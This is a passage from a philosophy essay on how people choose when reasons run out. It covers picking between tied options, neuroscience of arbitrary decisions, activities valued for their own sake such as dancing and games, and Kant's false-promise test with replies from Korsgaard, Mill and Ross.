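Tossing a coin over the first offer is harmless if she really is indifferent between Bangkok and Amsterdam plus £10. Amsterdam plus £10 is better than Amsterdam alone, so Bangkok is too, and she has a clear reason to refuse the second offer. She ends up with either Bangkok or Amsterdam plus £10, which she values equally.

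Danan's remedy for incomparable options is to select one deliberately. If the traveller decides to favour Amsterdam, she refuses the first offer and keeps her £10. If she decides to favour Bangkok, whether or not Amsterdam comes with £10, she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. Neither policy can leave her with a plain Amsterdam ticket. But her selections have to fit together, because if she deliberately took Bangkok and then deliberately took Amsterdam, she would be certain to lose the £10.

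The loss may prove little, because neither option was worse than the other each time she tossed the coin, so it is hard to say which toss was the mistake. Someone who thinks that rationality applies only to single choices could accept the loss as bad luck. But when the second offer arrives, the traveller knows that she has just given up an Amsterdam ticket and £10. It seems odd for her to let a coin decide whether to accept when she can see that accepting would leave her worse off than when she began.

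If she follows a fixed policy of favouring Bangkok, she behaves as though she ranked it above Amsterdam. She meets Hammond's requirements on these offers, since she would refuse the plain Amsterdam ticket whether or not she had just given up £10. Yet she doesn't think Bangkok is better. She settled on it because she needed to settle on something. An observer who saw only her exchanges would wrongly conclude that she preferred Bangkok, which is another reason to be careful about inferring aims from consistent behaviour.

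### Hunches and lots

The political theorist Peter Stone starts from the difference between causes and reasons. All human behaviour has causes, he writes, and usually those causes are also the person's reasons. But sometimes her reasons do not single out one option, and she must rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, separates picking from three things that resemble it: selecting from brute desire, acting on a hunch, and using a formal lottery such as a coin toss.

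Brute desire is the easiest to distinguish from selection between identical options. A shopper who craves tomato soup prefers it to mushroom, even if she can't say why, but she doesn't crave one of two identical tins of tomato more than the other.

Choosing on a hunch differs from merely picking, because a hunch can be right or wrong. Suppose the shopper has a vague feeling that something is wrong with the tin on the left, and takes the other. She thinks the tins may differ in a way that matters, although she can't identify the difference. If she opens her tin and finds that the soup has gone off, she has learned something about her hunch. A shopper who merely picked a bad tin was unlucky but not mistaken, because she had made no judgement about the tins.

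People who draw lots leave the selection to a device, usually for a reason. Machina's mother could simply pick which of her children gets the treat, but a coin toss is fair, and it also shows the losing child that she did not play favourites. If she just picked Abigail, Benjamin couldn't be sure of that, because he can't see why she picked as she did. So her decision to toss the coin is a choice, even though the coin's landing on Abigail's side reflects no reason to favour Abigail.

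Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, later set out four ways to proceed when reasons don't settle a choice: picking, randomising, deferring and judging. He thinks each can be appropriate. The choice between picking and randomising can matter when only one person is involved. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, argues that leaving a decision to a coin has a psychological benefit that other arbitrary methods lack. If so, a person may have a reason to toss a coin even when two options tie.

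Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and that neither is inherently better than the other. To justify a choice, a person can point to what makes her option better. A picker can't do that, but she can explain that she needed one of the options and that they didn't differ in any way she cared about. If someone asks the shopper to justify taking the left tin, this is a complete answer.

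### Brain activity before arbitrary and deliberate choices

If a person who picks relies on a process unrelated to her reasons, her brain activity might differ from that of a person who chooses. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, looked for a difference in the *readiness potential*, a gradual build-up of negative voltage that electrodes on the scalp detect before a voluntary movement. In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues had found that this build-up begins before people report having decided to move, which some philosophers and neuroscientists took as evidence against free will. But people in such experiments moved a hand or flexed a wrist for no particular reason and with nothing at stake.

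Maoz and colleagues recruited 20 people from the California Institute of Technology and the surrounding community, all of them active in social causes. Before examining the main results, they excluded one person for poor signal quality and another for very slow responses, which left 18. Each participant rated 50 non-profit organisations from 1 to 7 by how much she would like to support each with a $1,000 donation. She then saw 360 pairs of causes and pressed a key to choose the one on the left or the one on the right.

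The researchers promised participants that the donations were real and that a lottery would decide which ones were paid. In half of the trials, the participant's choice determined which organisation could receive $1,000. In the other half, both organisations would receive $500 if the lottery picked that pair, whichever key she pressed. Participants knew which kind of trial they were in, because the researchers told them. Occasional memory tests checked that they read the causes even when their choice made no difference.

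The $500 trials resemble the supermarket shelf in that both key presses have the same result, although the names on the screen differ. Participants responded in 0.99 seconds on average, compared with 2.33 seconds when the choice mattered. They selected the organisation they had rated higher in 52% of these trials, close to chance, compared with 91% when the choice mattered. They were also slower when they had given the two organisations similar ratings and the choice mattered, but similar ratings made no reliable difference to their speed in the $500 trials.

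Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary key presses, but the voltage before the deliberate ones did not differ significantly from zero. Another signal, which reflects preparation to move one particular hand, was the same in both conditions. Participants therefore seem to have prepared their movements in much the same way in both conditions, but to have decided differently which movement to make.

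To explain this, the researchers extended a model by Aaron Schurger and colleagues, in which a person moves when random fluctuations in brain activity accumulate enough to cross a threshold. Averaging many recordings aligned at the moment of movement produces a ramp, because the average includes only stretches of activity that end at the threshold. The ramp therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the person unconsciously decided to move when it began.

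In the extended model, random fluctuations settle arbitrary decisions, while the values that a participant attaches to the organisations settle deliberate ones. When fitted to the participants' response times and choices, the model predicted a ramp before arbitrary key presses and only a slight slope before deliberate ones, as in the researchers' recordings. If the model is right, the comparison between a picker and a chance device is close to literal. But Maoz and colleagues do not claim that the model is the only or the best explanation, and they cite an earlier study suggesting that both kinds of decision may share a mechanism.

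The evidence that the readiness potential is absent before deliberate choices is weaker than the evidence that it is present before arbitrary ones. A test for its absence was inconclusive in the original analysis, but moderately supported absence after the researchers measured the voltage against a baseline closer to the movement. Of the 18 participants, 14 showed a significant downward slope before arbitrary decisions, and 5 showed one before deliberate decisions. The researchers accept that the signal may be much smaller before deliberate decisions rather than absent.

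The longer response times for deliberate decisions could also have affected the comparison. To check this, the researchers compared each participant's faster deliberate decisions with their slower arbitrary ones, which reduced the average gap to 0.23 seconds. The difference in brain activity remained.

The experiment covers ties between results but not incomparable options. Even in the hardest deliberate trials, participants had already rated both organisations on a single scale, one point apart. To study the traveller's problem, researchers would need pairs that people could not rate against each other.

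Some participants may not have been picking in every $500 trial. When their ratings of the two organisations were at least four points apart, they pressed the key for the one they preferred 54% of the time, compared with 49% when the ratings were one point apart. The effect is small and the statistical evidence for it is mixed, but Maoz and colleagues suspect that some participants found it difficult to ignore their preferences, as they had been urged to, even though pressing the key for a favourite organisation could not earn it more money.

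## A dance: actions done for their own sake

A woman dances alone in her kitchen. She isn't rehearsing, nobody is watching, and she gets enough exercise already. The shopper wanted a tin for the dinner she would get from it, but the dancer seems to dance only for the sake of dancing. She also isn't picking, since she would much rather dance than sit down.

Some people think the dancer must be after something other than the dance. In his story about a stamp-collecting robot, Soares holds that actions have no worth of their own and that an agent rates them by what they achieve. One reader objected that dancing first of all achieves dancing, and that people may value features of an action regardless of what follows from it. Another replied that the action is only a particular sequence of muscle contractions. On this view, the dancer contracts her muscles to achieve a beautiful pattern of motion,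 or to let someone perceive one.

This reply defines the action very narrowly. If the action is only the contraction of muscles, almost everything anyone cares about counts as part of the outcome, including the dancing. But the dancer chooses between dancing and sitting down, not among sequences of contractions, most of which she couldn't describe. And the pattern consists of her movements; it isn't something they leave behind, as a pen leaves a line.

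### The same experience without the dance

Suppose someone offers the dancer a drug that will give her the exact experience of dancing while she lies on the sofa. If she dances for the experience, the drug is as good as the dance, and better on a day when her knees hurt. If she dances to bring a beautiful pattern into the world, she should refuse, because the drug produces no pattern. But she should then accept an offer to have a double with the same build dance the same steps in her place.

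| What she wants | The drug | The double |
|---|---|---|
| The experience | Accept | Refuse |
| The pattern of motion | Refuse | Accept |
| To dance | Refuse | Refuse |

The table describes a dancer who wants only one thing and trusts the people making the offers. A real dancer might refuse the drug because she fears side effects. She might also say that she wants the pattern only if she produces it herself. In that case, the result she wants is that she dances, so dancing is no longer a means to a separate result.

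A third offer is an anaesthetic that would let her dance perfectly but feel nothing. She would probably stop dancing if she took it, which shows that the feeling is a condition of her dancing, but not that it is her aim. She would also stop if she broke her ankle, and she doesn't dance in order to have an unbroken ankle.

Soares's story contains a test of the same kind. Some philosophers suspect that the robot cares only about a stamp counter in its own memory, so someone offers it a choice between a real stamp and a higher number on the counter, and it takes the stamp. The philosophers then suppose there must be another inner quantity, which goes up when the robot refuses to let anyone tamper with the first. Soares uses the story to argue against the idea that actions are ends in themselves, but it also counts against the idea that the dancer must be after a feeling. If someone explains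 each of her refusals by a subtler feeling, no offer could refute their theory.

Adrian Piper, in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, describes a swimmer who began for her health or to win races and has come to value swimming itself. Piper argues that someone who thinks of rational action as maximising utility must either treat this value as utility that she swims to obtain or leave it out of the theory. Piper finds the first description false of many people. For example, a woman who holds back from returning an insult, but not because holding back makes her happy, is not using restraint as a means to happiness.

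The complaint is fair against anyone who treats utility as a substance that people try to collect. It is weaker against Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the proposition "I swim" can have a desirability of its own. That desirability is a number that measures how much the swimmer wants to swim, and gaining it need not be her aim.

### Making and doing

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates making from doing. Making something, such as a house, serves an end outside the work, whereas in doing, "good action itself is its end". He has in mind the conduct of a good life rather than dancing, but he also opens the book with a more general claim, that some ends are activities and others are products apart from the activities. Where there is a separate product, he thinks it is by nature better than the activity that produces it. A shipyard that built the same ships with half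 the labour would lose nothing important to its purpose, but a dancer gains nothing by getting through a waltz in half the time.

Dancing still has something in common with a craft. Aristotle observes that in a craft, a person who errs willingly is preferable to one who errs unwillingly, while the reverse holds for practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. Dancing is like a craft by this test, since a dancer who stumbles on purpose to make her friends laugh shows more skill than one who trips. But a dancer makes nothing, and Aristotle's own example of such a skill is playing the lyre. A lyre-player's function is to play, and a good one's is to play well, so the activity has a standard even if it leaves nothing behind.

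The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes philosopher Candace Vogler's account, in which a person has a reason for a step in an action when it takes her towards completing that action. Some steps are means, as buying watercress is a means to making a salad. Others are parts of the action, as chopping the nuts is. A dancer can therefore give a reason for each movement. She shifts her weight as part of a turn, and makes the turn as part of the waltz. If someone asks why she is waltzing, she may have no larger action to mention. The waltz stops at the last bar, but she isn't waltzing in order to get there, so the point at which an action ends need not be the reason for doing it.

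Aristotle gives an argument that some reasons have to stop, as hers do. Suppose a man works only for money, wants money only to buy a car, and wants the car only to carry tools to a larger job. If this chain never reaches something he wants for itself, he has no reason to want anything in it. Aristotle concludes that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never end, and our desire would be "empty and vain". The man would also have no reason to want the job, the money or the car if the chain were a circle, with the car wanted only to drive to the job that pays for it.

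The argument being tested is that people who choose an action for what it is choose only by taste or at random. Aristotle's argument implies that the empty choices are those of someone who only ever chooses means. If a critic calls dancing pointless because it isn't for anything, and the dancer replies that she dances for her health but can't say what health is for, the critic would have to call health pointless too.

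But the chain could end in a state, such as being free of pain or having one's children safe, rather than in an action. Someone who chooses only by outcomes can agree that she values some of these states for their own sake. So Aristotle's argument refutes the view that nothing is worth choosing unless it leads to something else, but not the view that only outcomes are worth choosing. To refute the second view, he relies on a separate argument about the function of a human being, from which he concludes that the human good is itself an activity.

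The argument also doesn't show that every chain has the same final end, and Aristotle allows for several final ends before he settles on happiness. He also allows one thing to be both an end and a means. He says we would choose honour, pleasure, reason and every virtue even if nothing resulted from them, but we also choose them for the sake of happiness. Likewise, the dancer may be pleased that dancing keeps her fit and still dance for its own sake, provided she would dance even if it didn't.

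### Kant on beauty and the trouble with disinterest

A person who orders strawberry ice cream because she likes it has also reached the end of a chain of reasons, and she may have no further reason to give. Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement*, his 1790 book on beauty and on purpose in nature, describes a pleasure that serves no purpose but differs from this kind of liking. The *agreeable*, in his terms, pleases the senses, as a well-spiced dish does, and makes us want more of it. We call something *good* when it fits an idea of what it is for or ought to be. We can find a thing *beautiful* without having such a desire or such an idea.

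It also requires no *interest*, by which Kant means pleasure in the real existence of a thing. A man asked whether a palace is beautiful may say that he dislikes things made only to be gaped at, or that if he were alone on an island with a comfortable hut, he wouldn't take the trouble to wish a palace into existence. Kant accepts all this but says it doesn't answer the question, which is whether the man likes the palace as he contemplates it, however little he cares whether it exists.

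Kant also says that a thing has an end when the idea of it is a cause of it, as a builder's plan is a cause of a house. A tulip looks as though someone had arranged it, but when we find it beautiful we don't relate the arrangement to any end. He calls such a form purposive without a purpose. He contrasts the tulip with stone tools found in burial mounds, which have a hole as if for a handle. We may not know what such a tool was for, but we assume it had a use, so its shape doesn't strike us as beautiful in the same way.

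Someone who finds a tulip beautiful also thinks everyone else should take pleasure in it too, although Kant thinks no rule could prove her right. She would hardly say the same about a flavour of ice cream she likes.

Much of this applies to the dancer. When she improvises, no rule determines her next step, but some steps suit the ones before them and others spoil them. Another dancer can see the difference and argue with her about it. So she may be able to say more than "I like it", and she still has something to judge a dance by when she sets aside its uses.

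Kant's idea of purposiveness without a purpose fits less well. A dance may look that way to someone watching, but the dancer has an idea of the turn she is about to make, and that idea helps bring the turn about, so by Kant's definition the turn has an end. He adds that an end that is a source of pleasure always brings an interest with it.

The comparison fails on disinterest, which can describe a spectator or a chooser who is still only comparing possibilities, but not someone who carries one out. Kant says that to will something and to take an interest in its existence "are identical". A man can admire a palace without wanting anyone to build it, but a woman who did not care whether her dance took place would have no reason to dance. She could imagine two dances and find one lovelier without wishing to perform either, but to act on that judgement she must also want the lovelier dance to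 happen.

Kant offers her something better in a later passage, where he says that an interest can join a judgement of beauty once we have made it. Someone who loves a wild flower is glad that it exists, even though he has no purpose in mind for it. If he learns that a prankster has planted artificial flowers that look just the same, this interest vanishes at once. Kant also tells of a host who hid a boy in a thicket and had him use a reed to imitate a nightingale. The guests were delighted, but Kant thinks that nobody who knew of the trick would listen for long. The sound is the same either way, so the listeners must care about more than the sound.

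A dancer who refuses the drug seems to have this attitude to her own dancing. She is interested in the dancing really taking place, and her interest doesn't depend on anything further. Kant would not have extended this immediate interest to dancing, because he reserves it for the beauty of nature, which he connects with moral feeling. He thinks art can interest us only through its end.

### Sartre's painter and Gide's murderer

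In a 1945 lecture, Jean-Paul Sartre used art to explain a different feature of choice, the lack of a rule to follow. Critics had objected that if people invent their own values, as existentialists believed, it doesn't matter what they choose. Sartre described a student who had to decide whether to stay with his mother or go to England. He thought the student couldn't find the answer in any ethical system, Kant's included.

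Sartre compared the student to a painter. Nobody asks which picture a painter ought to paint, or blames him for not following rules laid down in advance. There is no predefined picture for him to copy, yet we don't call a Picasso canvas irresponsible. A painting's values appear as the painter works, in its coherence and in the relation between what he wanted to create and what he has made. Sartre denied reducing morality to aesthetics, but he said that both art and morality require invention.

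His critics thought this merely repeated André Gide's idea of the *acte gratuit*, or motiveless act. In Gide's novel *Les Caves du Vatican* (1914), a young man called Lafcadio pushes a stranger out of a moving train. He decides to spare the man if he can count slowly to twelve before seeing a light in the countryside, but he sees one at ten. Even this act may not be quite motiveless, since Lafcadio enjoys the thought of the police puzzling over a crime without a motive.

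Sartre replied that Gide did not know what a *situation* is, namely circumstances that force a person to choose. A person must stay single, marry and have no children, or marry and have them, and someone who refuses to decide still takes one of these courses. The student had to do something about his mother, whereas Lafcadio had no need to do anything about the stranger. Even so, according to The Philosophers' Magazine, the young intellectuals who followed existentialism confused freedom with the motiveless act.

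Having to choose does not by itself give anyone a reason to prefer one option. The shopper had to pick a tin without having a reason to prefer any of them. Sartre adds that reasons can appear during the work, which is most convincing for actions that take time. An improvising dancer can choose her fourth step in response to her first three, but she has no earlier steps to guide her first. A student who boards a ship to England has to commit himself before he can see how the choice turns out.

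Coherence is also a weak standard, because a cruel life can be as coherent as a kind one. Sartre does not rely on it alone. He compares Maggie Tulliver in *The Mill on the Floss*, who gives up the man she loves because he is engaged to someone else, with a heroine of Stendhal's who he thinks would have taken the man. He considers the two choices equivalent because both women aim above all at freedom. His account therefore still includes an aim, although it is so general that it permits opposite choices.

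### Games and borrowed goals

Unlike the woman in the kitchen, a rock climber is trying to get somewhere. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, compares his own climbing with the dancing he does alone with his headphones on. In both he enjoys the feel of his movements, and sometimes their grace. But when he climbs, he is trying to overcome an obstacle, and how economical and precise he has to be depends on the rock.

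Nguyen builds on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A marathon runner wants to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi, and a golfer wants the ball in the hole but won't drop it in by hand. Suits contrasts games with *technical activity*, in which a person values an end independently and uses efficient means to reach it. If the runner valued being at the finish line independently of the race, a taxi would be the better choice.

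Nguyen (2020), in *Games*, distinguishes the *goal* of a game from a player's *purpose* in playing. The goal is what the player tries to achieve during the game, such as crossing the line first. The purpose is her reason for playing at all. A professional poker player who plays for money wants to win because winning pays, which Nguyen calls *achievement play*. In *striving play*, a person adopts the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle to achieve it.

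A person can try hard to win a game without simply wanting to win. Nguyen gives an example from his own life. He and his wife are evenly matched at racquetball, and during a game he tries wholeheartedly to beat her. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he should accept if all he wanted was to win. But he could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make the games one-sided and spoil them.

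He also points to what he calls *stupid games*, which are fun only if the players try to win and most fun when they fail. In one, players put paper bags over their heads and stumble about trying to pull off each other's bags. Anyone who loses her bag is out, and the best part comes when the last player is groping around an empty floor, unaware that she has won. Players miss the point of the game if they care only about winning or don't try to win.

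These players choose actions in both ways. On the rock, the climber chooses each hold by where it will get her, much as the robot chooses each action by how many stamps it will produce. But she chose to climb for the sake of climbing. If she had only wanted to reach the top, she would have taken a helicopter. An observer who saw only the climb would think she simply wanted to be at the top.

The traveller who prefers being early to being late might have that ranking without aiming to bring anything about. Nguyen's racquetball player is the reverse case. He certainly aims to win, but an hour later he may not think winning was any better than losing. Nguyen calls winning a *disposable end*, one that a player adopts voluntarily and temporarily, pursues for its own sake, and can drop without much damage to his lasting values. Camp thinks such ends are not especially unusual, since people regularly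 take up hobbies like knitting or kickboxing for the sake of something else, such as their health.

Camp's examples show, and Nguyen agrees, that playing a game for the sake of the struggle is not always playing it for its own sake. A person can run marathons for the struggle but want the struggle only because it keeps her healthy. She is a striving player, but she might give up running if a pill did as much for her heart. The climber who loves climbing is different because the aim of reaching the top is part of the activity she values. Moving about on a rock face without that aim would be a different activity.

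The dispute about the dancer can also arise for games. *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, a discussion of Nguyen's work, describes striving play as pursuing an objective under constraints "for the sake of the experience of doing so". If only the experience counts, a drug that produced it could replace climbing a mountain. But the experiences Nguyen describes are often of having done something. A chess player who finds an elegant escape from a trap enjoys the fit between the problem and her own ability to solve it, which a spectator can't share. Suppose a friend had whispered the move to her and she had forgotten, so that it felt like her own discovery. If she would be disappointed to learn the truth, she wanted to find the move as well as to feel that she had found it.

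## A false promise: ruling out an action by its principle

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant imagines a man who needs money and knows he will never be able to pay it back. The man also knows that nobody will lend it to him unless he promises to repay it by a fixed date, and he hesitates over whether to make the promise anyway. If he decides against lying, he has a reason to reject something that would get him what he wants. That reason is nothing like the dancer's sense that one step suits the step before it, which was a reason to do something that need not lead anywhere.

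The borrower might decide against lying because, if the lie comes out, nobody will trust him again, and that could hurt him more than the loan would help. A cautious man might therefore make it a habit to promise only what he intends to do. But Kant points out that breaking such a habit can sometimes be to the man's advantage, and if he is honest only out of caution, he then has no reason to be honest. Kant also describes a shopkeeper who treats his customers fairly, charging everyone the same price, even a child, but does so for the sake of his profits. Kant wants to know whether the lie would be wrong even if it benefited the borrower.

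### Imagining that everyone does it

To find out, the borrower first states the principle he would act on, which Kant calls a *maxim*. His maxim is to borrow money when he is short of it and promise to repay it, although he knows he never will. Next he imagines this as a law of nature, so that everyone who is short of money does the same. Then he considers whether he could will that law and also act on his maxim.

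Kant thinks he can't. Lenders in that world would know that such promises were worthless and would laugh at his, so he would get no money. Kant concludes, "I can will the lie but not at all a universal law to lie".

The maxim includes a situation, an act and a purpose, and Kant judges them together. An actor can say "I'll pay you back on Friday" on stage without promising anything. A borrower can say it because she expects her wages on Thursday, and then lose her job. Her lender may lose as much as the liar's does, but she intended to keep her promise when she made it.

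The borrower can't pass the test by making his maxim very specific. Suppose he resolves to lie only on 3 March, and only to lenders with red beards. So few people would act on this maxim that promising would survive. But he would lie just as readily on 4 March, so the date isn't part of his reason for lying and doesn't belong in his maxim.

The borrower is relying on most people to keep their promises, and Kant isn't predicting that one lie will end lending. He observes that when we do something wrong, we still want the rule we're breaking to hold in general, and we make an exception for ourselves.

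### Hegel's charge and Mill's

In an essay of 1803, G. W. F. Hegel attacked another of Kant's examples, in which a man considers keeping something that its owner has left with him for safekeeping. If everyone kept such deposits, nobody would leave any. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, discusses Hegel's objection using the philosopher H. B. Acton's summary. The objection is that a system without deposits doesn't contradict itself, even though it contradicts a system that has them. The same is true of promises. If nobody believed them, people might lend only to those who could pawn a watch, or not lend at all. Hegel charges that Kant finds a contradiction only because he already assumes that the institution ought to exist.

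John Stuart Mill made a different complaint in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought Kant failed to find any contradiction in even the most immoral rules, and showed only that the consequences of everyone adopting them would be "such as no one would choose to incur". If Mill is right, the borrower who refuses to lie is still choosing by results, but by the imagined results of everyone lying rather than the actual results of his own lie.

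Korsgaard replies that the contradiction lies in what the borrower would have to will. In Kant's view, a person who wills an end, rather than just wishing for it, sees herself as the one who will bring it about, so if she is rational, she also wills the means. The borrower wills to get money by making a promise. If he also wills that everyone in need do the same, he wills a world in which his promise would not get him the money. Korsgaard calls this a *practical* contradiction because his act would defeat its own purpose.

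This answers Hegel in the cases of promises and deposits. The borrower needs the custom of promising to get the loan, so he can't be indifferent to whether it exists, even if he thinks it is foolish and the world could do without it.

It also answers a related objection by the philosopher F. H. Bradley, who thought that helping the poor should fail the test too, because if everyone helped them, there would be no poor people left to help. Korsgaard replies that the purpose of helping the poor is to relieve them, and a world without poverty achieves that purpose.

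Korsgaard's reply is weaker for acts like killing, which don't depend on an institution and work however many people do them. She can still rule out murdering a rival to get a job, because if everyone filled vacancies that way, the murderer would soon be a victim himself, and he has to stay alive to keep the job. But she concedes that killing for revenge is harder to rule out. An avenger who only wants his enemy dead can get what he wants even if everyone else takes revenge too. To condemn him, she would turn to another of Kant's principles, which requires us to treat people as ends in themselves.

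Kant's test may not rule out even a false promise. Suppose a man makes false promises to destroy people's trust in borrowers. If everyone did the same, he would succeed, so his act wouldn't defeat its purpose. Hegel's charge therefore keeps some force when people don't need the institution they abuse. The philosopher Fabian Freyenhagen thinks neither Kantians nor Hegelians can decisively defeat the other side.

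The test can also seem to condemn innocent plans. A traveller leaves home at six to avoid the traffic. If everyone left at six, she would be stuck in it, but nobody would call her plan unfair. A Kantian can answer that her real maxim is to travel when the roads are quiet. If everyone adopted it, drivers would spread out through the day and she could still have a quiet journey. A similar restatement doesn't help the borrower. If everyone in need lied whenever lenders were trusting, lenders would soon stop trusting borrowers, and he would get no money.

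Korsgaard's reading also answers most of Mill's charge. The borrower doesn't have to add up the harm that universal lying would do. His maxim would still fail if a world without promises were happier because fewer people were in debt. Korsgaard adds that Mill's reading would make Kant's argument circular, because it would build a concern for good consequences into the definition of a rational person when Kant is trying to show that reason and morality are connected.

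Mill is right that the borrower has to make a prediction, since he must work out how lenders would react if everyone lied. But the borrower uses that prediction only to check whether his plan would work in such a world, not to rank that world against others. Neither of his options would bring that world about. Suppose the lender is rich, will never miss the money and will never discover the lie. The narrow outcome of lying may then be better than that of honesty, but the maxim still fails for the same reason.

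The borrower's aim is to get the money. Lying would serve that aim, but Kant uses the aim to rule out the lie. So an aim can help determine what a person would be doing without being the standard he uses to decide whether to do it.

Scholars disagree about whether this is what Kant meant. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that a logical reading is more faithful to the text than Korsgaard's. On the logical reading, universal false promising is inconceivable because there would be no promises left to make. Korsgaard finds support for several readings in Kant's writings and suspects that he didn't notice the differences between them.

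On any of these readings, the borrower can lie without willing that anyone else do so. Korsgaard accepts that this involves no contradiction. Kant also needs the premise that a sufficient reason for one person is sufficient for everyone in the same situation. Korsgaard compares reasons with causes, since an event that is sufficient to cause another must do so every time. Likewise, if needing money were a sufficient reason for the borrower to lie, it would be sufficient for every needy person. But if they all acted on it, the lie would no longer get anyone money, and the reason would disappear. A liar who denies that his reasons must hold for other people can reject the argument at this step.

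### Reasons that look back

A woman borrows £50 from a friend and sincerely promises to repay it on Friday. When Friday comes, she has the money but would rather keep it. Kant's test is less useful here. In a note to his translation of Kant, Allen Wood argues that the test can disqualify particular maxims but can't establish a positive duty, such as the duty to keep promises. He adds that Kant later denied that anyone could prove, or needed to prove, that promises ought to be kept.

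The philosopher W. D. Ross answered more plainly in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that she should repay the money because she promised to. He observed that an ordinary person who keeps a promise is thinking much more of the past than of the future. He also asked readers to imagine that keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for the person who received it, while breaking it would do 1,001 units of good for someone else. He stipulated that the other consequences were equally good, so any loss of trust from breaking the promise is already accounted for. If only results mattered, the extra unit of good would make it right to break the promise. Ross thought that few of us would believe this.

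*The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz, 2020) distinguishes *telic* reasons, which are based on outcomes, from *responsive* reasons, which come from the situation in which a person acts. The fact that an act would result in five deaths is a telic reason, while the fact that the person has made a promise or that someone has a right is a responsive one.

Muñoz illustrates the role of rights with a well-known case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. If the wind blew him off, one person would die instead of five, which would seem to be for the best. Yet it seems wrong to push him. His right not to be pushed can explain why. Some philosophers instead count the badness of the push as part of its outcome, but Muñoz rejects this approach.

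We also recognise reasons of this kind for beliefs and feelings. Muñoz imagines a despot who offers someone a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The money might be a reason to get hypnotised, but it has no bearing on whether 2 + 2 = 5. Broad, in *The Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics* (1914), notes that sorrow, not hilarity, is the right feeling when a friend dies, even though sorrow rarely does any good.

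Belief and sorrow may be poor guides to action, because people often act to change the world but nobody believes or grieves in order to change it. Hurley, in *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle*, argues that this difference is easy to exaggerate. Everyone who completes an action brings something about in the minimal sense of making it true that she has done it. The woman who repays her friend makes it true that she has kept her promise. Someone who donates to famine relief also brings something about in a stronger sense, because her reason for donating is to prevent a famine. Hurley thinks that people usually keep promises out of respect for those they deal with, rather than to increase the number of kept promises.

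The two motives can lead to different choices. Suppose that if the woman defaulted, two other debtors would be so ashamed of her that they would repay their own loans. If she wants as many promises kept as possible, she should default. But if she is responding to her own promise, the other loans give her no reason to default.

Her reason for repaying isn't a matter of taste, because she still owes the £50 on a day when she doesn't feel like paying. If she stops liking strawberry ice cream, she loses that reason to order it. Her friend can also release her from the debt by telling her to forget it, which nobody can do with a taste. Her choice isn't arbitrary either. She can pick either of two identical £50 notes, but her promise settles whom she should pay, how much and when. So a person who sets results aside can have a reason to act that is neither a taste nor an arbitrary pick.

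Her reason for paying on Friday depends on what she promised, and she can be wrong about that. If she finds that she actually promised to pay on Saturday, the reason disappears, however strongly she felt it. This is true even if, as a sceptic might say, she acts on the promise only because she cares about keeping promises, and caring about that is just a more respectable kind of taste. Perhaps someone who didn't care would have no reason to keep the promise.

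Someone who judges by results could also explain why we take promises seriously. In a 1955 paper that Korsgaard draws on, John Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an action within it. A society might maintain the practice of promising because it does a great deal of good, while each person keeps a promise because she made it. If Rawls is right, results justify the practice, but the woman still bases her choice on what she has already promised.

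### When promises conflict or might fail

The main objection to responsive reasons is that they give little guidance in difficult cases. A woman has promised to meet a friend for coffee and comes across a road accident on the way. Ross thought she should stop and help. He called the duty to keep a promise *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. But he had no formula for deciding which duty was weightier, and thought people had to judge each case for themselves.

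Allowing no exceptions would remove some of the uncertainty, but it would have harsh consequences. Kant notoriously insisted that a person may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Most people aren't so strict in practice. As Broad remarks, people like to say you must never do evil to bring about good, but even those who think pain is an evil don't condemn their dentists for causing it.

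A person who judges by results can face the same difficulty, like the traveller who had not settled how to weigh weather against price. Ross can also explain why the woman who stopped at the accident still owes her friend an apology, and perhaps another coffee, even though she did the right thing. If her only duty had been to produce the best result, she would have fulfilled it by stopping, and it would be harder to say what the apology was for.

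Kant's borrower knows that he can't repay. Suppose instead that he thinks he has a 70% chance of repaying. If everyone in his position borrowed at those odds and lenders knew it, lending could continue. A lender would break even on average on a loan of £100 by asking for about £143 back, because 70% of £143 is roughly £100. So Kant's test doesn't rule out risky loans, but it does rule out passing one off as safe, since that works only if lenders don't expect it.

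A person who has made a promise may also have to choose between more and less reliable ways of keeping it. Ross discussed someone who has promised to return a book and sends it by post. In 1930 he held that she has done her duty only if the book arrives, however carefully she packed it. He later thought that her duty is to try. On either view, she has to predict whether the parcel will arrive, and she aims to get the book to its owner because she promised to return it.

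It is unclear how much risk of breaking a promise she may take. Suppose that any risk up to 5% is acceptable. She owes money to two friends and could post it to them in separate letters, each with an independent 4% chance of getting lost. She may post either letter. But the chance that at least one will get lost is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so posting both is impermissible if it counts as a single action. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a difficulty of this kind in 2006. She could avoid it by weighting the seriousness of each broken promise by its probability, but her reasoning would then look much like a calculation of expected utility.

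In 1914, judging acts by their results seemed to face a similar problem. Broad examined Bertrand Russell's view that the right act is the one that will probably have the best consequences. He pointed out that one act may have a more likely result while another has a better one. For example, the first might have a 90% chance of a result worth 6, and the second a 60% chance of a result worth 10. Multiplying value by probability favours the second, by 6 to 5.4, but Broad saw no reason to think that the product measured anything in the world.

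Theorems like Hammond's later gave him a partial answer. People who disagree with the theorems' conditions can still reject the method, but it is more fully worked out than anything available for promises. The objection from uncertainty therefore counts against responsive reasons because it shows that they are an incomplete guide to action, but it doesn't show that they are really just tastes.

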